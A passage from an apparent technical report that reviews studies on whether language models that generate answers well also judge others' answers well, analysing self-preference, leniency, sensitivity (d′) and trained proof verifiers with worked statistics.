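Liu and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the standard with each of the 15 models in turn. The correlation was generally lower with weaker models, though it was still about 0.9 on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-70B. This doesn't show how much of the original correlation came from shared preferences, because weaker models also give noisier judgments, which would lower the correlation anyway.

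A better check uses human preferences to measure both generation and judging. Liu and colleagues compared the 23 models' positions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies, with their scores on HelpSteer3, a judging test made from pairs of replies in which human raters clearly preferred one. The correlation was 0.81. Tastes shared by the voters and raters may contribute to this correlation, but GPT-4o's preferences cannot explain it.

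### Questions with known answers

Studies can avoid the problem of taste by using questions that have correct answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on MATH500 (mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). Each model answered the questions, then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Judging accuracy, measured only on pairs with exactly one correct answer, correlated with answering accuracy at 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+.

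The design builds in part of this correlation, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. Imagine a judge that always picks its own answer without reading either. If it gets a share a of the questions right, the other model gets a share b right, and their mistakes are unrelated, its judging accuracy is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

When b is 50%, this equals a. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score 80% as a judge, and one that answers 30% correctly would score 30%. Answering and judging scores would correlate perfectly across such models, even though none of them judged anything.

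Real judges are less extreme, but strong ones come close when their own answers are wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and on these two tests it was more common in stronger models.

Most of the strong models' self-preference was nevertheless justified. In the MATH500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict also reduced unjustified self-preference. But if a judge does well mainly because its own answers are good, that doesn't show it can evaluate two answers from other models.

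In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models from four families on nine kinds of task, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Each model attempted the problems and then marked solutions from all 21 models, including itself. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate at marking, including when the solutions came from other families, so self-preference alone does not explain the link.

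However, stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own model family than weaker solvers did, and slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the judges' own.

Accepting wrong answers can cancel a judge's benefit. Lu and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, measure that benefit as the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the judge accepts. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and its judge accepts 90% of the correct answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points. In the experiments, better solvers did not gain more from checking their own work.

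One likely reason is that the newer models check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A reasoning model's generation score therefore partly measures how well it evaluates its own work.

Judging can also involve generating. *Variation in Verification* (2025) describes cases in which judges worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how often judges accepted correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. This makes sense if judges re-solve the problem, because a judge that gets a hard problem wrong will reject the correct answer for not matching its own. A high correlation between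 generating and judging ability is unsurprising when judges re-solve the problems.

### Why one study reports a weak link

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) concludes from 11 models and 21 tasks that generation and judgement are only weakly correlated. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper's plots show that the models that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge better.

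The weak correlations answer a different question. For each model, Lin and colleagues looked at individual questions and asked whether the model judged another model's answer correctly more often when it could answer the question itself. Let G record whether the model answered correctly, J whether its verdict was correct, and A whether the answer it judged was correct. They calculated the correlation between G and J with A held constant:

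r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)] / √( (1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²) )

Of the 33 correlations they report for three of the datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

Only the correlation across models bears on separability, and it can be perfect even when answering and judging are uncorrelated across questions within each model. Suppose three models answer 60%, 75% and 90% of questions correctly, and each judges answers as accurately as it produces them. If each model's mistakes in the two roles fall on unrelated questions, the correlation across questions is 0 for every model, but the correlation across models is 1.

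Correlations between right-or-wrong scores on single questions can also have a low maximum. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and judges 90% correctly, the Pearson correlation between the two scores cannot exceed 0.53, even if the model misjudges every question it answers incorrectly. A threshold of 0.5 for a strong link is therefore very demanding on easy tasks.

The question-level results still suggest that knowing the answer to a question is only part of what a model needs to judge someone else's answer to it. The judges were also lenient, on average marking 11 to 22 percentage points more answers as correct than really were. This leniency affects the comparison across models too, because Lin and colleagues scored judging with ordinary F1, which gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers.

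When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. They present this as a way to make generation scores better predict judging ability. The method works largely by turning judging into a comparison with the model's own answer, so the verdict depends on whether that answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than half the questions.

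*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) reports a generally positive correlation between generation and judgment, though it was much weaker for Gemma-2-9B than for some other models. Because each correlation is computed within a single model, it cannot show whether better generators make better judges.

### Whether judging tests agree with one another

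If evaluation were a separate ability, models' scores on different judging tests would correlate even after controlling for general capability. Two studies suggest that these scores do not always correlate even without that control.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) asked models to judge whether requests or replies were safe and compared their verdicts with human labels. The judges' scores on three datasets were not significantly correlated. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst judges of requests in several languages but the best on English requests with new slang or references to recent events.

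The researchers also compared how well the study's ten general-purpose models judged with their scores on standard benchmarks. Scores on knowledge tests correlated with judging performance at an average of 0.62 on the multilingual dataset and 0.68 on the new-slang dataset. Instruction-following scores showed no significant correlation. But with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations.

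*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can rank in nearly opposite orders at detecting two kinds of error. Seven models chose between a good answer and one with a planted flaw, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. The rankings for spotting these two flaws correlated at −0.86. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did 11 points better on omissions.

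Seven judges are too few for a firm conclusion, and −0.86 comes from the most striking of many possible comparisons. But the pattern reappeared when the researchers used a different model to write the flawed answers. If it holds more widely, a judging score that combines several kinds of error could hide large differences between judges, and "evaluation" might be several abilities instead of one.

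### The missing factor analysis

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put several generation tests and several judging tests into one factor model. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 models from 9,523 questions, but like the earlier factor studies, it did not test how well models judge other models' answers.

The closest attempt is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which analysed 18 models' scores on safety tests for AI agents and on two capability benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. In one of the safety tests, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The first principal component, which explained 48.7% of the variance, grouped R-Judge with the two capability benchmarks and a test of resistance to malicious instructions. This would fit the idea that judging ability goes with general capability.

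The result is fragile. When the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores, the first component's share fell to 40.8%, and no factor stood out from random data in a parallel analysis. They also included only one judging test, which is too few to reveal a separate evaluation factor.

### A product test on published scores

A rough version of the missing analysis is possible with the scores Liu and colleagues published for 23 models. They did not run one, so the calculations below are original to this report.

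Two of the benchmarks measure generation. Arena-Hard gives a win rate for replies to difficult requests, and MixEval uses questions with known answers. The other two measure evaluation. HelpSteer3 compares a model's choices with human raters' choices, and AlignEval compares them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. The table gives the correlations for all the models and for the 11 ranked highest on Chatbot Arena.

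| Pair of tests | Roles | All 23 models | Top 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard and MixEval | Both generation | 0.72 | −0.40 |
| HelpSteer3 and AlignEval | Both evaluation | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Arena-Hard and HelpSteer3 | One of each | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| Arena-Hard and AlignEval | One of each | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| MixEval and HelpSteer3 | One of each | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| MixEval and AlignEval | One of each | 0.83 | 0.39 |

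These four tests show no evaluation factor separate from generation. If evaluation were separate, the product of the two correlations within roles would be larger than the products across roles. Across all 23 models, the product within roles is 0.70 before rounding, smaller than the two products across roles, 0.73 and 0.83. The estimated correlation between the generation and evaluation factors, φ, is 1.02 or 1.09, depending on which pairs are used. Sampling error can explain estimates slightly above 1.

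The lower estimate, 1.02, is more trustworthy because it comes from the two pairs that do not match Arena-Hard with AlignEval. AlignEval consists of replies to Arena-Hard's requests, so a model that understands those requests well has an advantage on both tests.

The result depends on which generation tests are used. Arena-Hard and MixEval correlate less with each other than either does with the judging tests, which suggests that they measure somewhat different kinds of generation. Their weaker correlation lowers the product within roles and makes a separate evaluation factor harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also published scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow precise instructions. Replacing either generation test with IFEval lowers φ to between 0.92 and 0.96, which would make between 7% and 15% of the variance in evaluation separate from generation.

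Twenty-three models are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between Arena-Hard and MixEval runs from about 0.45 to 0.88. If the true value were at the top of that range and the other correlations stayed the same, the lower estimate of φ would drop from 1.02 to 0.93. The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when six of the 23 are versions of Llama 3.

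The scores suggest that size isn't the only reason models that generate better also judge better. Among the seven models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, scores on Arena-Hard and HelpSteer3 still correlate at 0.94. Release date could be the common cause instead, since each newer version of Llama and Qwen in this group scored higher on both tests than the one before. A larger study of judging could test this by removing the effect of release date before looking for factors, as in Krakauer's study and *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

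### What happens among the strongest models

The correlation between Arena-Hard and AlignEval is 0.94 across all 23 models, but only 0.34 among the top 11, compared with 0.93 among the other 12. Most of the evidence that good generators are good judges therefore comes from comparing weak models with one another and with strong ones.

Range restriction explains much of the drop. The standard deviation of the Arena-Hard scores is 22.7 points across all the models but only 8.1 among the top 11. By the standard formula, this narrower spread alone would reduce a correlation of 0.94 to about 0.71. The observed correlation of 0.34 is lower still, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.33 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with either a strong link or no link among the best models.

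Eleven models are too few to establish much about how the two generation tests are related. The correlation between the tests is −0.40, but it rises to 0.05 without three Llama models that scored well on MixEval and had the three lowest Arena-Hard scores in the group. The product test is also unreliable here, because one choice of pairs gives φ² = 0.47 and the other gives −0.88, which is impossible for a square.

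*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a larger study, compared 54 models' judgements with those of people and found a similarly unclear order at the top. Llama-3-70B came first with a correlation of 0.880, while GPT-4.1 had 0.862 and the newer Llama-3.3-70B had 0.860. These differences are so small that the order may mean little. But Llama-3-70B did much worse than Llama-3.3-70B on both judging tests in Liu and colleagues' data, so one test isn't enough to show which is the better judge.

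The models in Liu and colleagues' table are also old, all dating from early 2025 or before, and none is a reasoning model. For a developer choosing among current frontier models, the top 11 are a closer comparison than the full table, but they are too few to show whether the best generator is also likely to be the best judge.

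## Where judging departs from general capability

The strongest models in Liu and colleagues' data were too few and too old to show whether the best generators of 2026 are also the best judges. Kong and colleagues tested newer models in both roles on university mathematics and concluded that the two abilities don't correspond. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that the models differ greatly in how strictly they judge, and apparently much less in how well they tell valid proofs from invalid ones.

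### Writing proofs and judging them

In one part of the benchmark, models write proofs for 200 undergraduate and 45 doctoral-level problems. An automatic verifier, which Kong and colleagues trained on experts' marks, checks whether each proof is valid. In the other part, models judge the 888 proofs that experts had already marked. Thirty-one of the doctoral-level problems appear in both parts, with 91 proofs to judge, so the researchers could compare proof writing and judging on the same problems.

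Across 11 entrants (ten models, with GPT-5.5 entered at two reasoning settings), the Spearman correlation between writing proofs and judging them, measured by balanced F1, was 0.21. Writing correlated much more strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78), and negatively with accepting valid ones (−0.49). For full credit on an invalid proof, the judge also had to explain the error correctly.

Kong and colleagues give no margins of error for these correlations. With 11 entrants, the usual approximation gives the 0.21 correlation a 95% confidence interval of −0.44 to 0.72, and the 0.78 correlation an interval of 0.35 to 0.94. The overall relationship could therefore be anywhere from moderately negative to nearly as strong as those earlier studies found.

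The low correlation between writing and judging proofs, 0.21, also depends heavily on one model and a small number of valid proofs. The published percentages imply that only 23 of the 91 proofs were valid, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the best writer of proofs, accepted 53% of those. On the full set of 888 proofs, it accepted 79% of the valid ones. Without the two GPT-5.5 entries, the correlation rises to 0.61. With all 11 entrants, it is 0.75 when the judging scores come from all 888 proofs and the writing scores from all 45 doctoral-level problems. The problems are then no longer matched, but the judging scores are based on nearly ten times as many proofs.

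### Strictness and sensitivity

The other two correlations have opposite signs, as we would expect if better provers were stricter judges, rejecting more proofs, valid or invalid. If they were simply more discerning, they should be better both at rejecting invalid proofs and at accepting valid ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. Suppose each proof gives a judge some impression of how sound it is. Impressions of valid proofs follow one bell curve, and impressions of invalid proofs follow another, centred lower. The judge accepts every proof whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and strictness is the position of the threshold. The earlier formula for d′ amounts to adding z(true positive rate) and z(true negative rate), and half the difference between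 them measures leniency:

leniency = [z(true positive rate) − z(true negative rate)] / 2

A leniency of 0 means the threshold is midway between the two curves, and a positive value means the judge leans towards accepting.

A judge with a d′ of 1.4 and a threshold midway between the curves would accept 76% of valid proofs and reject 76% of invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of 76. If it lowered its threshold by one standard deviation, it would accept 96% of valid proofs and reject 38% of invalid ones. Its balanced F1 would fall to 55, even though it could still tell the proofs apart equally well. GPT-5.5 and the much weaker gpt-oss-120b received almost exactly these scores, respectively, on the full set of proofs.

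Kong and colleagues do not report sensitivity. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from their published rates, which count only the verdict, not the explanation.

| Judge | Doctoral-level proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | d′ | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 46.1% | 78.4% | 73.8% | 1.42 | 0.07 |
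| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.5% | 91.5% | 55.2% | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.9% | 82.5% | 66.9% | 1.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.7% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 16.7% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.38 | 0.98 |
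| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.38 | 0.98 |

Sensitivity (d′) barely correlates with proof-writing scores among the 11 entrants. GPT-5.5 wrote 22 times as many correct doctoral-level proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but its d′ is only 0.04 higher. The Spearman correlation between d′ and the doctoral-level score is 0.19, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.71, and for the undergraduate score it is 0.01. Each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most of the differences in d′ could be chance. Only GPT-5.2 has a d′ far from the others.

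Leniency varies far more, from almost none to more than one standard deviation. Better provers tended to be stricter judges (a correlation of 0.50), but Claude Opus 4.8 was the most lenient.

The identical rates in the last two rows look like a copying error. If so, the gpt-oss-120b row is probably the wrong one, because its acceptance rate is slightly higher (95.3%) when explanations are graded too, which should be impossible. The error would hardly change the result. With explanations graded, gpt-oss-120b scored 32.0% on invalid proofs, so its true rejection rate is at least that high. Even at 32.0%, its d′ would be 1.21, the same as Kimi K2.6's.

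Judges can have good reason to be strict. Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs as too strict, typically because it objected to a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation. Some of this strictness may come from the instructions, which told judges to be conservative about steps without enough justification. The answer key is also strict, and counts a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors in it, even ones that a small correction would fix. Claude Opus 4.8 may have noticed some of these small errors and decided that they didn't matter.

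Strictness is hardly a skill in itself. Making a judge stricter is easier than making it more sensitive, because developers can change its instructions, or ask it several times and accept a proof only if every verdict is favourable.

### Whether the test hides differences in sensitivity

The way Kong and colleagues selected proofs may have made the judges look more alike. To find proofs that were hard to judge, they had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate several times and kept the ones on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs that were obviously right or wrong, which most judges would have marked correctly. It would also have removed flawed proofs that Intern-S2 accepted every time, on which a better judge could have shown its advantage.

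The filter can't have been very strict, though, because Intern-S2 accepted 95% of the valid proofs in the final test. If its verdicts had varied a lot on most of those proofs, it would have accepted far fewer.

A smaller sample gives a different result. Kong and colleagues set aside 94 of the proofs to test their own verifier, and published three ordinary models' results on them for comparison. The rates give a d′ of 1.18 for GPT-5.5, 1.09 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.75 for Intern-S2, the same order in which they rank as provers. But with so few proofs, each value has a standard error of nearly 0.3, and the judges may have had reference solutions that they did not have in the main test.

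d′ can also be misleading when judges differ this much in strictness, because it assumes that impressions of valid and invalid proofs are equally spread out. Under that assumption, if Claude Opus 4.8 were strict enough to accept only 79% of valid proofs, as GPT-5.5 does, it would reject 75% of invalid ones, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 73%. But flaws range from glaring to almost invisible, so impressions of invalid proofs could easily be more spread out. If their spread were one and a half times that for valid proofs, Opus would reject only 64% of invalid proofs at that level of strictness and Intern-S2 only 61%, which would make GPT-5.5 clearly the best judge of the three.

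The published rates are not enough to determine which assumption is right. If judges gave each proof a score from 0 to 100, researchers could compare them at the same level of strictness without assuming anything about the spread. The table is good evidence that strictness explains much of the variation in balanced F1, but weaker evidence that good and poor provers are equally discerning.

Kong and colleagues have another argument for a mismatch, based on types of error. Unjustified steps, false claims and incomplete arguments accounted for 30% of GPT-5.5's own failures as a prover, but 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted. They conclude that a model which avoids an error in its own work may still miss it in someone else's. That may be true, but the same errors accounted for 84% of the invalid proofs that Intern-S2 wrongly accepted. The 88% and 84% figures could mostly reflect how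 common these errors are in the test.

### Whose answers the judge marks

A judge's scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* tested this with 15 models, from 2-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times, then judged samples of answers from all 15 models.

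Judges had much more difficulty detecting the errors of stronger generators. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. For fairness, the comparison included only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every judge.

The likely reason is that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks sound. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger generators' solutions.

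Greater leniency towards polished work could explain part of the fall in detection, because judges also accepted more of the strong generators' correct answers. But it is unlikely to explain all of it. If, for example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of Llama's correct answers and 98% of Qwen3's, its d′ would still fall from 1.75 to 1.10.

This effect needn't change how judges rank against one another, since it makes the task harder for all of them. Problem difficulty matters more for separability, because it changes how closely judging accuracy follows solving ability. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard ones, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% among the better solvers. On hard verbal reasoning problems, judges did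 worse than guessing, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to their solving ability.

The models that Kong and colleagues tested solved an average of 29% of the doctoral-level problems, so a weak link between writing and judging those proofs would fit the pattern. The pattern also means that a single correlation between generation and evaluation depends as much on the mix of problems as on the models.

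The same experiments measured how much a judge helps when it filters a generator's answers. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma-2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller judge, and neither added more than about 10 points.

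### Checking oneself and checking others

Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from filtering answers with a judge, also depends on how closely the judge and the generator are related. When strong solvers acted as judges, the gain was smallest on their own answers and largest on answers from other model families.

Verifier gain assumes that the solver can keep trying until the judge accepts an answer. To test the measure in practice, Lu and colleagues paired 12 models with one another, using each as both solver and judge, and allowed up to ten attempts. The predicted gains matched the real ones more closely with ten attempts than with three.

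Verifier gain can make strong models look worse at checking their own answers than they are, because those answers leave less room for improvement. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 27 points for a model that solves 40% of problems, but by only 6 points for one that solves 90%. A strong model with no bias would therefore show a larger gain when checking answers from other families, because most of the other models are weaker.

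The rate at which judges accept wrong answers avoids this problem, and it also rose with solving ability when models judged their own answers or those of models in the same family. This may be because strong models trust reasoning that resembles their own, or because their errors are harder for any judge to catch, as *Variation in Verification* found.

Lu and colleagues measured resemblance by converting the solutions into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, more similar pairs were more lenient and had lower gains. But models of similar strength may also write similar solutions, so the comparison doesn't fully separate resemblance from difficulty. A better test would give one strong model's wrong answers to both its relatives and equally capable unrelated models, and check whether the relatives accept more of them.

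Lu and colleagues extended the study to 37 models by adding base models, which have not been post-trained to solve problems. They could then compare Qwen models before and after post-training, which raised solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models were better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. Whether training in generation improves evaluation may therefore depend on whose answers the model evaluates.

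An ordinary evaluation factor can't represent this, because it gives each judge the same level of ability whichever model wrote the answer. If a judging test used only answers from Qwen models, Qwen judges would be at a disadvantage unrelated to their judging ability in general. A fair test needs answers from many model families and should report results for each family separately.

Judges were also more useful on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science or common sense, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) was another task they improved less, even though the product can be checked without redoing the multiplication. The check applies both the original matrices and the claimed product to a random list of numbers and compares the results. Lu and colleagues explain the smaller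 improvement by saying that no such shortcut exists, but it does, and the models evidently got little benefit from it. A task that is easy to check in principle may not be easy for a judge that doesn't know or use the method.

### Judging research proposals

All the tasks so far have answers that experts or a computer can mark as right or wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make a much less clear-cut judgment about which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

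Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

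The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%, but that estimate applies only to the clearest cases. Before the discussions and the selection of confident judgements, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above guessing. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 guessed at random, we would expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from about 41% to 60%.

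Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. When it rated each proposal separately, its score rose similarly, from 46% to 58%. However, these results come from the same pairs, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that help explain the low scores. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probability that models gave to their preferred one by up to 25 points.

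These results are evidence that the judging tasks are difficult, not that judging is separable from general capability, even though models improved enormously at other tasks over the same period. When nearly every model scores close to chance, the differences between them are mostly noise, which does not correlate with anything. A test of general capability on which every model guessed would also fail to correlate with other tests.

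The test may also underestimate models and people. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Judgments made with more thought might agree more often.

Results are very different when models can run experiments and learn from them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program wrote the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute to match the best attempt by a human expert, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

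Low scores on TASTE are compatible with good judgement about experiments whose results can be measured. TasteVal also requires judgement, since a model designing a series of experiments has to decide which idea to try next and whether the last one worked. The two benchmarks therefore don't establish that models are good at producing research ideas but bad at judging them. The main difference between the benchmarks is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a model can see the effect of a bad choice in the next result, and the final score measures how well the solution works. In TASTE, a model has to predict the preferences of a small group of people without seeing how any of the projects would turn out. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, and Opus 5.5 was not among the models in the TASTE study.

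### Writing hard questions and finding errors

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests another kind of judgement by having models set questions for one another. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. The model that wrote the question could accept each answer or point out a specific error. If it claimed an error, other models decided whether the claim was right, and people settled the cases on which those models disagreed.

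A question counted only if the model that wrote it could answer it, and if that answer survived criticism from the seven other models. This prevented models from winning by asking impossible or meaningless questions.

Marro and colleagues then estimated two strengths for every model, one for answering questions and one for setting them:

P(model b's answer to a question by model a survives) = σ(βb − αa − δ)

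Here βb is the strength of the model answering, αa is the strength of the model that set the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than that model's usual questions. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two strengths are equal and the question is typical, the answer survives half the time.

Across the eight models, the two strengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.69. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that they are distinct capabilities. But with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.94. The estimates also contain measurement error, which would lower the correlation even if both strengths depended on a single ability.

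It is also unclear how much of α reflects evaluation. A model can score highly by writing difficult questions, which is a form of generation, or by finding errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered estimating these strengths separately but found that they could not distinguish them with their data. When no error is found in an answer, either the question was easy or the model that wrote it missed a mistake. Separating the two would require several models to look for errors in the same answers.

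A further analysis comes closer to measuring error-finding alone. Using GPT-5.4 as the standard, Marro and colleagues found that between 88% and 96% of each model's criticisms were sound, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But a good critic must also find the errors that are there, and a model that objects only to blatant mistakes can miss most of them even if nearly all its criticisms are sound.

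Ruling on a specific objection was easier still. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a single model to settle the disputes, the resulting rankings correlated with the human-based ones at 0.98 or higher, even when that model was GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering questions. This correlation doesn't measure how often GPT-3.5 ruled correctly, because mistakes in individual rulings can cancel out in a ranking. Its task was also much narrower than judging a whole proof, because another model had already identified the supposed error.

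## Can judging be improved on its own?

Correlations across models cannot show whether training could raise judging alone, because developers may simply have improved writing and judging together. A more direct test is to take one model, train a copy of it in only one role, and measure both roles before and afterwards. A useful summary is the transfer from writing to judging:

transfer = gain in judging from training to write / gain in judging from training to judge

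If training a model to judge raises its judging score by 10 points, and training it to write raises that same score by 2, the transfer is 20%. Transfer should be near 100% if judging and writing are a single ability, provided both kinds of training work equally well, and near 0 if the two abilities are unconnected.

Training can raise a model's judging score without making it a better judge. The model may only have become stricter or more lenient, or learned the conventions of one test.

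### A specialised proof verifier

To mark the proofs in their benchmark, Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that was among the weakest judges they compared. They used about 2,000 proofs with expert annotations. The model judged each proof, and a second model rewarded it according to how closely its verdict and explanation matched the experts'.

Most of these proofs were flawed, which could have taught the model to reject proofs too readily. The researchers therefore had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted as valid. The finished verifier judges every proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight times.

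On 94 proofs kept out of training, this verifier reached a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. The table shows how the score changed with each added component. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and leniency are calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | d′ | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
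| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| With eight unanimous runs | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 | 1.86 | −0.11 |
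| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 | 1.18 | −0.25 |

Training accounts for about four fifths of the rise in sensitivity (d′), and the repeated runs account for the rest. But some of the training mainly changed how strict the model was. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised d′ by only 0.10, and the extra annotated proofs hardly changed it. The largest gain came with the repaired proofs. This may be because a repaired proof differs from the original mainly at the error, so comparing the two teaches the model which differences matter.

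Repeating the runs added little because the verdicts were mostly the same. If the eight runs had been independent, a verifier that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs in a single run would have accepted 0.814⁸, or 19%, under the unanimity rule. It actually accepted 79.4%. Most of its mistakes therefore recurred across runs, and more runs would not remove them.

The trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its improvement over the original model. With 94 proofs, each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the lead of 0.45, from a single run, could be chance. The trained verifier may also have had an advantage because its training data included other marked proofs of the same problems, from which it may have learned where attempts tend to go wrong. Kong and colleagues describe only the 94 proofs as new to the verifier, not the problems.

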